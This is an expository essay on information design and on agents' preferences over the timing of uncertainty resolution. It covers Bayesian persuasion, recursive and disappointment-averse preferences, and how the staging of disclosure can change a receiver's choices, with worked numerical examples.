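# Steering agents that care about when uncertainty resolves by controlling what they learn

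## How disclosure steers a choice, and when its timing should not matter

Information design is the branch of economics that studies how one party can influence another's choices by controlling what the other learns. The *sender* controls the information, and the *receiver* learns from it and then chooses. In the basic models, the sender does not change the receiver's odds or prizes and influences the choice only through a *disclosure plan*, a rule fixed in advance that specifies which signals to send, in which states of the world and at which times. A fund manager chooses a disclosure plan when deciding between monthly and yearly statements, as does a hospital when deciding whether patients hear their test results one by one or all together.

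The textbook receiver maximises expected utility. It gives every outcome a number, weights each number by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total. It cares about what happens but not about how it finds out. Many people do care how they find out, as do the agents in many formal models. Some want to know early, some want not to know until the day itself, and some want to avoid getting the news in instalments. A sender can use these preferences too, but seeing how much they add to its power requires a comparison with the ordinary case, in which disclosure works only through beliefs.

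### What a sender can do to beliefs

The receiver starts with a *prior*, its probabilities before any signal arrives. When it sees a signal $s$, Bayes' rule gives its new probability (the *posterior*) for each state $\omega$:

$$\Pr(\omega \mid s) = \frac{\Pr(s \mid \omega)\,\Pr(\omega)}{\Pr(s)}$$

Multiply both sides by $\Pr(s)$ and add up over all the signals that might have come, and the right-hand side collapses to the prior:

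$$\sum_s \Pr(s)\,\Pr(\omega \mid s) = \Pr(\omega)$$

A Bayesian receiver's posteriors average to the prior, so a sender cannot raise the receiver's confidence on average. A plan that includes a signal that would raise the belief must also include one that would lower it. If signals arrive on several dates, the receiver's successive probabilities form a *belief path*, and the expected change at each step is zero.

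Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, proved that Bayesian rationality requires only that the receiver's posteriors average to the prior. The sender can produce any distribution of posteriors that meets this requirement. To do so, the sender sends signal $s$ in state $\omega$ with probability equal to the posterior on $\omega$ that $s$ should produce, times the overall probability of $s$, divided by the prior on $\omega$. The sender can therefore choose among these distributions directly, without considering wording or evidence.

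### The prosecutor and the judge

Their example, now the standard one, has a prosecutor (the sender) who wants a conviction whatever the truth. A judge (the receiver) wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers both kinds of error equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both start with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing which witnesses to call and which tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full result.

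The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts 30 percent of the time if the investigation is perfectly revealing. The prosecutor can raise the conviction rate to 60 percent.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The prosecutor designs an investigation that returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and three sevenths of the innocent ones (another 30), and "innocent" for the remaining 40. Half of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" result are guilty, so when the judge sees that result, her belief that the defendant is guilty is 0.5. She is then indifferent, and by convention an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers, so she convicts. When she sees "innocent", her belief is 0 and she acquits. She convicts with probability 0.6, and her average belief equals the prior, since 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

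No investigation can produce more than 60 convictions, because there are only 30 guilty defendants and the judge convicts only if at least half of those she convicts are guilty.

The judge knows the investigation's design and why the prosecutor chose it, so she is not deceived. Listening to the result neither helps nor hurts her. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, she is right about all 40 defendants she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70. The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the information. A fully revealing investigation would have made the judge right every time.

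### Reading the answer off a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow also gave a geometric method that applies well beyond the courtroom example. It starts with a plot of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. The prosecutor's plot is a step, at 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and at 1 from 0.5 upwards. If a signal splits the prior into two posteriors, the sender's expected payoff is the height at the prior of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the plot. The highest expected payoffs achievable at each prior form the *concave envelope*, the lowest concave curve on or above the plot.

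In the example, the envelope is $2\mu$ for beliefs from 0 to 0.5, where $\mu$ is the probability of guilt, and stays at 1 after that. At the prior of 0.3 it equals 0.6, which is the prosecutor's conviction rate. The two ends of the rising line, beliefs 0 and 0.5, are the posteriors he should aim for. The recipe above then gives the probability that the investigation points to guilt when the defendant is innocent, which is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7. Above a prior of 0.5 the envelope and the step coincide, and the prosecutor gains nothing from an investigation because the judge already convicts.

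Disclosing nothing is optimal if the sender's payoff is concave in the receiver's belief, and full disclosure is optimal if it is convex. Partial disclosure can be optimal when the payoff is neither. The prosecutor benefits from it because a judge who puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 is well short of convicting. Making her surer of innocence does not hurt him, since she was going to acquit anyway.

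In this construction, the vertical axis can show any payoff that depends on the receiver's belief, even one that does not come from an action, such as the receiver's own hope or dread. Kamenica and Gentzkow remarked on the link to models in which agents have preferences over what they believe.

### Commitment

The 60 percent depends on *commitment*, meaning that the sender is bound to the plan it announced and the receiver knows it. Without commitment, the prosecutor would claim guilt in every case, and the judge would ignore him. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, use the same example to measure the value of commitment. If the prosecutor can only make unverifiable claims that don't directly affect anyone's payoff (cheap talk), he gets no convictions. If he can commit but the law forbids him to randomise, he does best to reveal everything and gets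 convictions in 30 percent of cases. With full commitment, he gets them in 60 percent. They also prove that, in nearly all settings with finitely many states and actions, a sender benefits from commitment exactly when its best plan involves randomising, as the prosecutor's does with innocent defendants.

Kamenica and Gentzkow list cases where law or custom gives a real sender this power to commit. American prosecutors must hand over material evidence favourable to the accused, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*. Medical researchers must register a trial before they enrol anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. Schools publish grading policies. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the prosecutor could keep his results private and release only vague but verifiably true statements without changing what happens in equilibrium. Where a sender cannot commit, the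 sender's payoff with commitment is still an upper bound, since no other form of communication gives a higher one.

Commitment is harder when a plan runs over several dates. A sender that has promised to stay silent until Friday must keep that promise on Wednesday, when it may by then prefer to speak.

### Why free information cannot hurt this receiver

The judge's break-even result is an instance of a general theorem. Write the receiver's best attainable expected utility at belief $\mu$ as

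$$W(\mu) = \max_a \sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,u(a,\omega)$$

where $u(a,\omega)$ is the utility of taking act $a$ in state $\omega$. For any single act the sum is a straight line in the belief. $W$ follows whichever line is highest, so it is convex: it bends upwards or runs straight, and never bends down. The average of a convex function over several posteriors is at least its value at their average, and their average is the prior. An expected-utility receiver that looks first and chooses afterwards therefore does at least as well, in expectation, as one that chooses blind. It does strictly better unless some single act would be optimal after every possible signal. For the judge acquittal is such an act, since at 0.5 it is still as good as conviction, and she breaks even.

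The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, but the idea is older. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces it through Leonard Savage's 1954 textbook, a neglected 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The statistician David Blackwell extended the idea from comparing some information with none to ranking sources of information. As Kosenko (2021) states the result, one experiment is more informative than another if every expected-utility maximiser prefers it, which is equivalent to saying that the second can be produced by adding noise to the first. A receiver of this type always wants the fullest disclosure on offer, and the sender gets its influence by withholding some information.

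In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms spells out the theorem's conditions. Looking must not itself reduce the agent's utility, and it must not disturb the thing observed, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. The theorem fails under evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news of one's performing it would be. Skyrms's example is a version of Newcomb's problem with two boxes, one closed and the other holding a thousand dollars. A good predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The evidential agent declines a free peek into the closed box because it expects that after peeking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and that expectation is evidence that the closed box is empty. *Can free evidence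 be bad?* reports a similar failure for agents whose beliefs are imprecise, so that no single probability represents them.

### When the receiver can no longer act

Once the agent has no choice left to make, as after placing a bet or sitting an exam, new information is *non-instrumental*. The formula for $W$ then contains only one straight line, so $W$ is itself straight, and its average over the posteriors equals its value at the prior. Every disclosure plan is therefore worth the same. In *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2024) state that an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between learning the outcome at once, learning nothing until the end, and any other form of disclosure.

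The condition "can no longer act" has to be read strictly, because most early news helps people plan. Someone who learns in March what next year's income will be can adjust this year's spending. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) separate that planning value from what they call a "pure psychic preference" for early or late resolution. To isolate this preference, we need a case with nothing to plan, such as one in Chew and Epstein's (1989) *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution*. A doctoral student is committed to a fully paid month in France. The examiners have graded his papers but not published the results, and he can learn his grade before he leaves or when he gets back. Some people would want to know before leaving and others would rather not. Chew and Epstein regard either preference as perfectly rational, though an expected-utility maximiser would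 have neither.

### One prize, three trees

The indifference rests on a principle about gambles that unfold in stages. Suppose an agent stands to win 100 dollars, payable on Saturday, with probability one half. The organiser can settle the matter in any of these ways:

- **Early.** He tosses a fair coin on Wednesday, in front of the agent.
- **Late.** He tosses the same coin on Friday.
- **Gradual.** On Wednesday he tosses a coin to choose between two bags of four tickets, one with three winning tickets and the other with one. On Friday he draws a ticket from the chosen bag.

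The agent's probability of winning then follows one of these paths:

| Tree | Monday | Wednesday | Friday | Chance of this path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Late | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Gradual | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/8 |
| | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 |
| | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

If we multiply the probabilities along each branch and add up the branches that end in a win, every tree gives one half. Under the principle of *reduction of compound lotteries*, a lottery over lotteries is worth the same as the single lottery with the same final odds. An agent that applies this principle to stages separated by real time values all the trees equally. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) describes the standard model as a theory of choice among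 probability distributions over final outcomes, and these trees all have the same distribution.

Chew and Epstein distinguish the stages of a lottery from the dates on which they resolve. Reduction is a timeless axiom. Its real-time counterpart is timing indifference, under which an agent does not mind whether a given coin lands today or tomorrow. They pair it with consistency, which requires the agent to still endorse today's ranking when tomorrow comes. Given some continuity, the two conditions together imply that tomorrow's preferences have the expected-utility form. An agent that departs from expected utility but sticks to its plans must therefore care about timing in some cases, and a sender may be able to find out which ones.

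Segal (1990) showed that, in the timeless version, reduction, continuity and compound independence (replacing one branch of a staged gamble with a better one improves the whole) jointly imply expected utility. Reduction alone, or compound independence alone, places no restriction on preferences over one-stage lotteries. A theorist can therefore drop reduction and keep compound independence. This gives recursive preferences, where the agent values a staged gamble by working backwards from its last stage. *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* provides experimental evidence for dropping reduction. People violated it when choosing among one-stage lotteries, two-stage lotteries and their one-stage equivalents, with all the probabilities known.

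### Two routes of influence

A sender can steer a choice in two ways, and they obey different limits.

Disclosure can *move the belief at which the agent acts*. The prosecutor's signal, for example, arrives before the verdict and changes the judge's probability of guilt, which changes her action. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model contains only this route, because the sender cannot change the receiver's payoffs. The averaging constraint limits the distributions of beliefs the sender can induce, and the concave envelope gives the sender's highest achievable expected payoff.

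The sender can also *attach a disclosure plan to an option* to make that option more or less attractive. The agent need not wait for a signal before choosing. Its beliefs are still at the prior, but it knows how each option would keep it informed afterwards. Suppose an agent values the gamble as much as a sure 48 dollars when it comes with the late tree above, but only as much as a sure 42 when it comes with the gradual one. (These sure amounts are the gamble's *certainty equivalents*.) If the alternative is a sure 45, the agent takes the gamble with the late tree but takes the money with the gradual tree. The odds and the agent's belief at the moment of choice are one half in both cases, so the averaging constraint does not prevent this. The sender can only change the choice when the sure alternative lies between the two certainty equivalents. If it were 50 dollars, or 40, switching trees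 would not change the decision.

Dillenberger describes an experiment by Bellemare, Krause, Kröger and Zhang (2005) that has this structure. Participants committed in advance to investing the same amount in each of three periods, so they could not use later news to adjust. One group knew it would hear the result of every draw, while the other knew it would hear only the final return. The group that expected to hear every result invested significantly less.

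The second route does not work on an expected-utility receiver if the promised information is non-instrumental, because every tree with the same final odds has the same certainty equivalent for that receiver. It can work if the agent will be able to use what it learns, since a promise of useful information is valuable to any agent. It can also work when the agent cannot use the information but cares how its uncertainty resolves.

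## Agents that prefer early, late or all-at-once resolution

In the classic models, agents that care how their uncertainty resolves still know the odds, update by Bayes' rule and carry out their plans. They differ from an expected-utility maximiser only in how they combine the stages of a gamble, and a sender that controls the stages can exploit that difference.

### Valuing a gamble backwards

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for an agent that ranks gambles partly by when their uncertainty resolves. No single utility function over the payoffs can represent such an agent's choices, so their model uses two functions and works backwards. With an early and a late date, the agent first takes the ordinary expected utility of whatever will still be open after the early date. It then applies a second function, $\Phi$, to the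 result and averages again:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\Phi\big(\mathbb{E}[\,u(x)\mid \text{what the agent knows at the early date}\,]\big)\big]$$

If $\Phi$ is a straight line, the two averages merge into one and the agent doesn't care when uncertainty resolves. The agent prefers early resolution if $\Phi$ is convex and late resolution if it is concave. Early news spreads out the inner averages, and spreading out the inputs of a convex function raises its average.

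An agent with $u(x) = x$ and $\Phi(v) = v^2$ has an even chance of receiving 100 or 0 on Saturday. If the sender discloses the result on Wednesday, the agent will then hold either 100 or 0. The squares of these amounts average 5,000, so the gamble is worth a sure $\sqrt{5000}$, or about 70.7. If the sender waits until Friday, the agent still holds an even gamble on Wednesday. Its expected value is 50, which squares to 2,500, so the gamble is worth a sure 50. The agent would therefore trade the gamble for a sure 60 only if the sender will wait until Friday.

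The sender can also give the gamble a value between these two by disclosing part of the result on Wednesday. For this agent the gamble is worth $100\sqrt{1/4 + s^2}$, where $s^2$ is the variance of its Wednesday probability of winning. The gradual tree with the two bags of tickets, which moves that probability to 3/4 or 1/4, gives 55.9. The sender can produce any value from 50 to 70.7 but none outside that range, so it can't influence the agent's choice when the alternative is a sure 45 or a sure 75. If the square root replaces the square, the ranking reverses, and the gamble is worth 25 with early disclosure and 50 with late disclosure.

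An agent can prefer early news without being fond of gambling. The agent above looks fond of gambling because, with $\Phi$ as the square, it values the early coin above its average winnings. Suppose instead that $u$ is the fourth root of the prize and $\Phi$ is still the square. The gamble is then worth 25 if disclosed early and 6.25 if disclosed late, so the agent prefers early disclosure even though it dislikes risk in both cases.

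Chew and Epstein use probability instead of money to measure the strength of the preference, by finding the late coin that the agent likes as much as a given early one. In the first example, the agent is indifferent between the early fair coin and a late coin that wins with probability 0.707. They also describe a case where timing should matter much less. A student about to go on holiday knows that one of two schools has made him an offer but not which one. He likes the schools equally, so the news won't tell him whether his future is better or worse. Both branches then have the same value in the Kreps-Porteus formula, whatever the shape of $\Phi$, and a sender gains nothing by changing when the student gets the news.

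### The price of knowing early

Most economists meet these preferences in the form that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin gave them in 1989. The agent's utility at date $t$ depends on its consumption $c_t$ and on its uncertain utility from the next date on:

$$U_t^{\rho} = (1-\delta)\,c_t^{\rho} + \delta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_t[\,U_{t+1}^{\alpha}\,]\big)^{\rho/\alpha}$$

Here $\delta$ is the discount factor. The agent's relative risk aversion is $1-\alpha$, and its elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily it shifts consumption between dates, is $1/(1-\rho)$. The agent prefers early resolution exactly when its risk aversion exceeds the reciprocal of that elasticity. An economist who picks $\alpha$ to match attitudes to risk and $\rho$ to match attitudes to saving therefore also fixes a timing preference, perhaps without meaning to.

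In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) calculated how strong that preference is at the parameter values common in finance. They imagine an agent that learns its uncertain lifetime consumption month by month. Someone offers to reveal all of it next month, in return for a fixed fraction of the agent's consumption now and at every later date. The agent can't use the information to change its consumption. Its timing premium is the largest fraction it would give up.

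| How consumption grows | Risk aversion | Elasticity | Timing premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent shocks to growth, constant volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 23% or 29% |
| Persistent shocks to growth, changing volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 24% or 31% |
| Independent shocks | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 6.8% or 9.5% |
| Rare disasters with a constant probability | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters with a persistent, varying probability | 3 | 1 | 42% |

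The first two rows use Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron's long-run risks model, a leading explanation of why shares have returned so much more than bonds. In that model the agent would give up about half its consumption to eliminate the risk, so a premium of 30 percent just to learn the outcome sooner is very large.

Epstein and colleagues' formulas show where the premium comes from when the elasticity is 1 and volatility is constant. In that case, the logarithm of the agent's utility is an average term minus a penalty for risk. If the agent learns about all the shocks next month, a shock due $t$ months later adds to the penalty in proportion to $\delta^{2t}$, because discounting a quantity by $\delta^t$ multiplies its variance by $\delta^{2t}$. If the agent learns about each shock only when it arrives, the shock adds to the penalty at that point, and the addition is discounted only by $\delta^t$.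 Over all months, the penalty with monthly news is $1+\delta$ times the penalty with early news, which is almost exactly double for a monthly $\delta$ of 0.998. At a risk aversion of 10, the penalty is 0.64 with monthly news and 0.32 with early news, and the difference is worth 27 percent of consumption.

Epstein and colleagues think premiums of this size are implausible. They ask why anyone would give up a quarter of their consumption for news they cannot use, though they admit that this is an appeal to introspection, on which people may differ. Anxiety can't explain the premiums within this model. An anxious agent would demand more for bearing a risk the longer it had to live with it, so its choices would shift as the date came closer, and recursive preferences exclude such shifts. The figures are better read as a property of the equations than as an estimate of what people would give up,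 but they are still the relevant figures for a sender facing an agent that does run on these equations.

One estimate from a real person's decisions instead suggests a preference for late resolution. Harold Zuercher managed a bus fleet, and his engine replacements have been a test case for models of dynamic choice since John Rust studied them in 1987. Replacing an engine costs money now and resolves some of the uncertainty about breakdowns early, whereas keeping the old one leaves it unresolved for longer. Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, fitted a version of the Epstein-Zin model to his record. They rejected indifference to timing and found that he probably preferred late resolution. The inference depends on the rest of the model being right, since they never observed him choosing directly between early and late news.

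### All at once or in instalments

The Kreps-Porteus agent treats each date by the rules of expected utility and lets the dates differ. Another family of models treats all dates alike and drops expected utility within each stage. It rests on axioms from Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, which Dillenberger restates for gambles that unfold over time:

- **Time neutrality.** The agent doesn't care when its uncertainty resolves, provided that all of it resolves in a single stage.
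- **Recursivity.** This is compound independence applied to real time: a better branch makes the whole gamble better.

Together with continuity and a preference for more money, these axioms reduce every staged gamble to a series of simple ones. The agent replaces each last-stage gamble with its certainty equivalent, treats those sure amounts as the prizes of the stage before, and repeats this until it reaches the present. It values every simple gamble by the same rule, which need not be expected utility. If it isn't, the number of stages can change the value the agent gives the whole gamble.

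An agent has a *preference for one-shot resolution* if it never likes a staged gamble better than the single-stage gamble with the same final odds. Such an agent is equally happy to hear everything on Wednesday or everything on Friday, but it never prefers to hear part on Wednesday and the rest on Friday, and it may like that less. The *gradual resolution premium* is the amount it would pay to replace the staged gamble with the single-stage one. The idea goes back to *The aversion to the sequential resolution of uncertainty* (Palacios-Huerta, 1999), which attributed the preference to disappointment.

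Dillenberger proved that a preference for one-shot resolution is equivalent to a form of the certainty effect, the extra weight people give to an outcome that is sure. An agent that evaluates a gamble by working backwards replaces each later stage with a sure amount it values equally. These amounts then become possible outcomes of a larger gamble, so they are no longer sure and lose the extra weight. Dillenberger also considered agents that can act on what they learn. For those that prefer one-shot resolution, full information is at least as good as any other information source in every decision problem, but partial information can be worse than none.

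People may well prefer resolution that is both early and all at once. Dillenberger's example is an anxious student who wants the final grade as soon as possible but would rather wait than hear the marks question by question. But early news is often partial, so an agent that welcomes all early news can have little dislike of getting it in instalments. Grant, Kajii and Polak (2000), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Non‐expected Utility Models*, found that if an agent always weakly prefers early resolution, the recursive forms of the most common alternatives to expected utility almost reduce to the Kreps-Porteus model.

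### A ladder of small disappointments

Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion makes the cost of instalments easy to calculate. An outcome disappoints if it is worse than the gamble's own certainty equivalent, and the agent multiplies the weight of disappointing outcomes by $1+\beta$. If its utility is linear in money, a prize $x$ with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing, is worth

$$\frac{p}{1+(1-p)\beta}\;x$$

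At $\beta = 0$ this is the expected value. At $\beta = 1$ disappointments count double, and an even chance of 100 is worth 33.3. The agent prefers one-shot resolution if $\beta$ is zero or more, and gradual resolution if $\beta$ is between −1 and 0.

Now suppose that a sender discloses the result of the same even gamble in small steps. The agent's probability of winning starts at one half, and each message raises or lowers it by $1/N$ with equal chances, where $N$ is even. The messages stop when the probability reaches 0 or 1. Since the upward and downward moves are equally likely and equal in size, the agent's probability is correct at every point and its overall chance of winning is still one half.

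A sender that already knows the result can produce these moves with noisy signals. From the middle of a four-rung ladder, the sender first says "up" with probability 3/4 if the agent has won and 1/4 if it has lost. By Bayes' rule, the agent's probability of having won then becomes 3/4 after "up" and 1/4 otherwise. At the 3/4 rung, the sender says "up" with probability 2/3 if the agent has won and never if it has lost, so another "up" proves that it has won.

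To value the ladder, let $V_k$ be the value of standing on rung $k$. Each message is a fair coin between a better rung and a worse one, and landing on the worse one is the disappointment, so an agent with $\beta = 1$ weights the two by 1/3 and 2/3:

$$V_k = \tfrac{1}{3}V_{k+1} + \tfrac{2}{3}V_{k-1}, \qquad V_0 = 0,\quad V_N = 100$$

This is the gambler's-ruin problem from probability theory, in which a player bets one coin at a time until he either reaches a target or goes broke. Here the agent values the ladder as an expected-value maximiser would value it if each move went up with probability only 1/3. Rearranging the equation gives $V_{k+1}-V_k = 2\,(V_k - V_{k-1})$, so each rung adds twice as much value as the one below it. It follows that $V_k = 100\,(2^k-1)/(2^N-1)$, and at the middle rung

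$$V_{N/2} = \frac{100}{2^{N/2}+1}$$

| Rungs | Size of each move | Average number of messages | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 4 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 9 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 25 | 3.0 |

With two rungs, the first message reveals the outcome, so resolution is one-shot and the agent values the gamble at 33.3. This is 16.7 less than the average winnings of 50, and the difference is the ordinary risk premium. With four rungs, the value falls by another 13.3, to 20. This further loss is the gradual resolution premium. A sender can therefore get the agent to choose a sure 25 instead by attaching the four-rung ladder to the gamble. With ten rungs, the agent would choose even a sure 4.

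However, the sender can only lower the gamble's value to this agent. No disclosure plan makes it worth more than 33.3, its value when everything is revealed at once. For an agent that likes instalments, the sender can raise the value instead by disclosing in steps. The general formula replaces the 2 with $1+\beta$, and at $\beta = -0.5$ the gamble is worth 66.7 in one step, 80 with four rungs and 97 with ten.

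The walk also has no fixed length. On the four-rung ladder, the chance that it is still going after $2n$ messages is $1/2^n$. Suppose a sender with a deadline runs the walk in rounds of two messages and reveals the answer outright if the agent is still in the middle at the deadline. The gamble is then worth 25.9 if the deadline comes after one round, 22.6 after two and 21.2 after three, so most of the loss in value comes from the early rounds.

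### Almost down to the worst prize

Dillenberger's general result is that any gamble can be split into a finite series of stages that leaves the final odds unchanged but brings the gamble's value arbitrarily close to its worst prize.

In his construction, the agent watches many tosses of a fair coin and wins if most come up heads, with one more toss to break a tie. The true chance of winning is one half however many tosses there are. But the agent values each toss as if heads had a probability below one half, and at that probability a majority of heads becomes very unlikely over many tosses. For the agent with $\beta = 1$, the even chance of winning 100 is worth 25.9 with three tosses, 21.0 with five and 12.2 with eleven.

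Other odds need only small changes. If the chance of winning is below one half, an opening stage assigns the surplus probability of losing directly to the loss. If it is above one half, an agent that loses the first run of tosses gets a second. With several prizes, the sender first splits the lottery between the best two into stages, until it is worth little more than the lower prize. The sender then mixes the result with the third-best prize and repeats the process down to the worst.

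The theorem covers more agents than those with a preference for one-shot resolution. It requires, roughly, that the agent value any two-prize gamble as if the better prize were less likely than it is. Many agents that follow rank-dependent utility, another standard alternative to expected utility, meet this condition. Dillenberger shows that, of these, only expected-utility maximisers prefer one-shot resolution in every case. An agent may therefore like some partial disclosures and still be vulnerable to a plan that destroys nearly all of a gamble's value.

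This works only if the agent treats every message as a separate stage. It fails on an agent that reduces the whole series to its final odds before choosing, and on one that knows it can ignore the messages until the last, because that agent can treat the series as a single stage. In a study by Bellemare and colleagues, investors put in less when they expected to hear every result, as the model predicts, though the study used only three draws.

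Dillenberger suggests that risk aversion and the gradual resolution premium together may help explain why people buy overpriced insurance on cheap goods. He quotes the columnist Tim Harford's example of a retailer that charged 1.70 dollars a week to insure a 90-dollar phone. That is almost 90 dollars a year, when a fair price would have been nearer 9 dollars. An uninsured owner faces a small gamble every week, and the policy removes all of these gambles.

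Disappointment aversion also makes an agent willing to give up more consumption for early news about its lifetime consumption. In Epstein and colleagues' calculations, an Epstein-Zin agent with a risk aversion of 2 and an elasticity of 1, facing independent shocks, would give up 0.9 percent of its consumption to learn everything next month. They compared this agent with a disappointment-averse one that puts the same value on lifetime risk when all of it resolves together. The disappointment-averse agent would give up about 23 percent, because month-by-month news exposes it to hundreds of small disappointments.

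### A doctor who chooses the order

A sender who has to disclose may still be free to choose the order. *Optimal Information Transmission* (Ma 2015) studies a doctor who has several chances to speak to a patient of Gul's type. Each message divides the patient's possible states of health into groups, and each later message must divide them at least as finely. For example, a patient might have a benign tumour with probability 0.4, a malignant one with probability 0.4 and no tumour with probability 0.2. The doctor can give the full diagnosis at once, or first say whether there is a tumour and later say which kind it is. After each message the patient chooses whether to act, for instance by having an operation, and his choice can change his prospects. The doctor wants what is best for the patient but may not know his $\beta$.

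Ma works through a simplified case in which the patient's actions make no difference. His state of health is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The doctor has two chances to speak and must reveal the exact state by the second. The table compares these ways of doing it:

| First message | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| The exact state | 2.826 | 3.286 |
| Whether the state is the best one | 2.754 | 3.381 |
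| Whether the state is in the upper or lower half | 2.727 | 3.387 |

We calculate the entries by working backwards. In the last row, where $\beta = 0.5$, a patient who has just heard "lower half" faces a gamble between 1 and 2 that he values at 1.571, and one who has heard "upper half" faces a gamble between 3 and 4 that he values at 3.471. Before the first message, he therefore faces a gamble between 1.571 and 3.471, which he values at 2.727 because he puts extra weight on the disappointing half.

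The patient who dislikes instalments is best off hearing everything at once. If the doctor has to split the news, he loses less when she first says whether he is in the best state, because the 40 percent of patients who are then have nothing left to learn. For the patient with $\beta = -0.5$, the ranking reverses. Ma describes the doctor as stating probabilities in instalments, but the calculation is for a patient who learns facts in instalments. When the doctor changes only her wording, the figures apply only if the patient treats that wording as a staged gamble.

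Ma proves that the full game, with actions and an uncertain doctor, always has an equilibrium in which neither side would want to depart from its plan at any point. The proof assumes that the doctor learns nothing about the patient's $\beta$ from watching what he does, and it doesn't establish which order of messages she will choose. Using the figures above, if she thinks the two kinds of patient equally likely, the average value is 3.056 for telling everything at once, 3.057 for starting with the halves and 3.067 for starting with whether he is in the best state. Of these options she should choose the last, although it isn't the best for either kind of patient.

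## A well-meaning sender and an agent whose beliefs affect its welfare

Ma's doctor must eventually reveal the whole diagnosis and can choose only the order. A well-meaning sender can often leave things out too, sometimes at the receiver's request. James Watson, who co-discovered the DNA double helix, had his genome sequenced on condition that the report omit one gene, apolipoprotein E, because of its association with Alzheimer's disease. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* describes his case and notes that late-onset Alzheimer's is heritable and has no cure.

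An expected-utility maximiser has no reason to make that request, since free information cannot hurt it. The request makes sense if knowing is itself unpleasant. An agent has *belief-based utility* if its welfare depends directly on what it believes, apart from what happens. We can write its welfare as $u(a,\nu)$, where $a$ is its act and $\nu$ is its belief when it acts. For a fixed act, $u$ is linear in $\nu$ for an expected-utility maximiser but can be nonlinear for an agent with belief-based utility.

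### From psychological games to anticipation

The idea entered economics through game theory in 1989, when John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced *psychological games*, in which a player's payoff can depend on beliefs as well as moves. *Language-based Games* (2013) gives the example of Bob, who is deciding whether to propose to Alice. He wants to surprise her either way, so his payoff from proposing is higher the less likely she thought a proposal was, and his payoff from not proposing is higher the more likely she thought it was. A payoff table that lists only "proposes" and "does not propose" cannot express this.

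Andrew Caplin and John Leahy applied the idea to anticipation in 2001, with a theory in which people feel hope or dread now about what may happen later. In *The supply of information by a concerned expert* (2004), they used this theory to study how much a policy maker should tell an ill-informed citizen. They showed that the answer can't be determined from a utility function inferred from people's choices in the standard way.

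The model in *Emotional Agency* (Kőszegi, 2006) helps to explain why. A patient's utility is $w$ times what he now expects his health to be, plus $1-w$ times what it turns out to be. When he decides alone, whatever improves his expected health also improves his hopes, so $w$ doesn't affect his choices. But a doctor who knows more than he does can make him hopeful at the expense of his health, or the reverse. Her decision therefore depends heavily on $w$, which she can't learn by watching what he chooses for himself.

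Dread and hope depend on the level of a belief. In other models, as *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (2019) explains, welfare depends on how the belief changes. Those models cover suspense, surprise and the pleasure of good news. The Kreps-Porteus agent also has belief-based utility, since its function $\Phi$ assigns a value to what it believes on Wednesday.

### Disliking information but wanting it

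*Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2018) gives the fullest treatment of a benevolent sender. In its model, the sender commits to a disclosure plan and wants only to maximise the receiver's expected welfare. Commitment is plausible if a regulator sets the plan before anyone knows the facts, or if patients have a legal right to their results, so the doctor can choose only which tests to run.

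The working paper *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2015) describes a job candidate who could find out, five minutes before a talk, whether his slides contain embarrassing typos. If he has his laptop, he wants to know so that he can fix them, but otherwise he would rather not know, because he would be self-conscious throughout the talk. He is *psychologically information-averse*, meaning that he dislikes information when he can't change his action in response, but *behaviourally information-loving*, meaning that he likes information when he takes into account what he can do with it.

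Both attitudes are visible in the curvature of a graph. An agent is psychologically averse to information if $u(a,\nu)$ is concave in the belief for every act, and psychologically information-loving if it is convex for every act. For the behavioural attitude, the relevant curve is the agent's welfare when it acts as well as it can at each belief:

$$U(\nu) = \max_a u(a,\nu)$$

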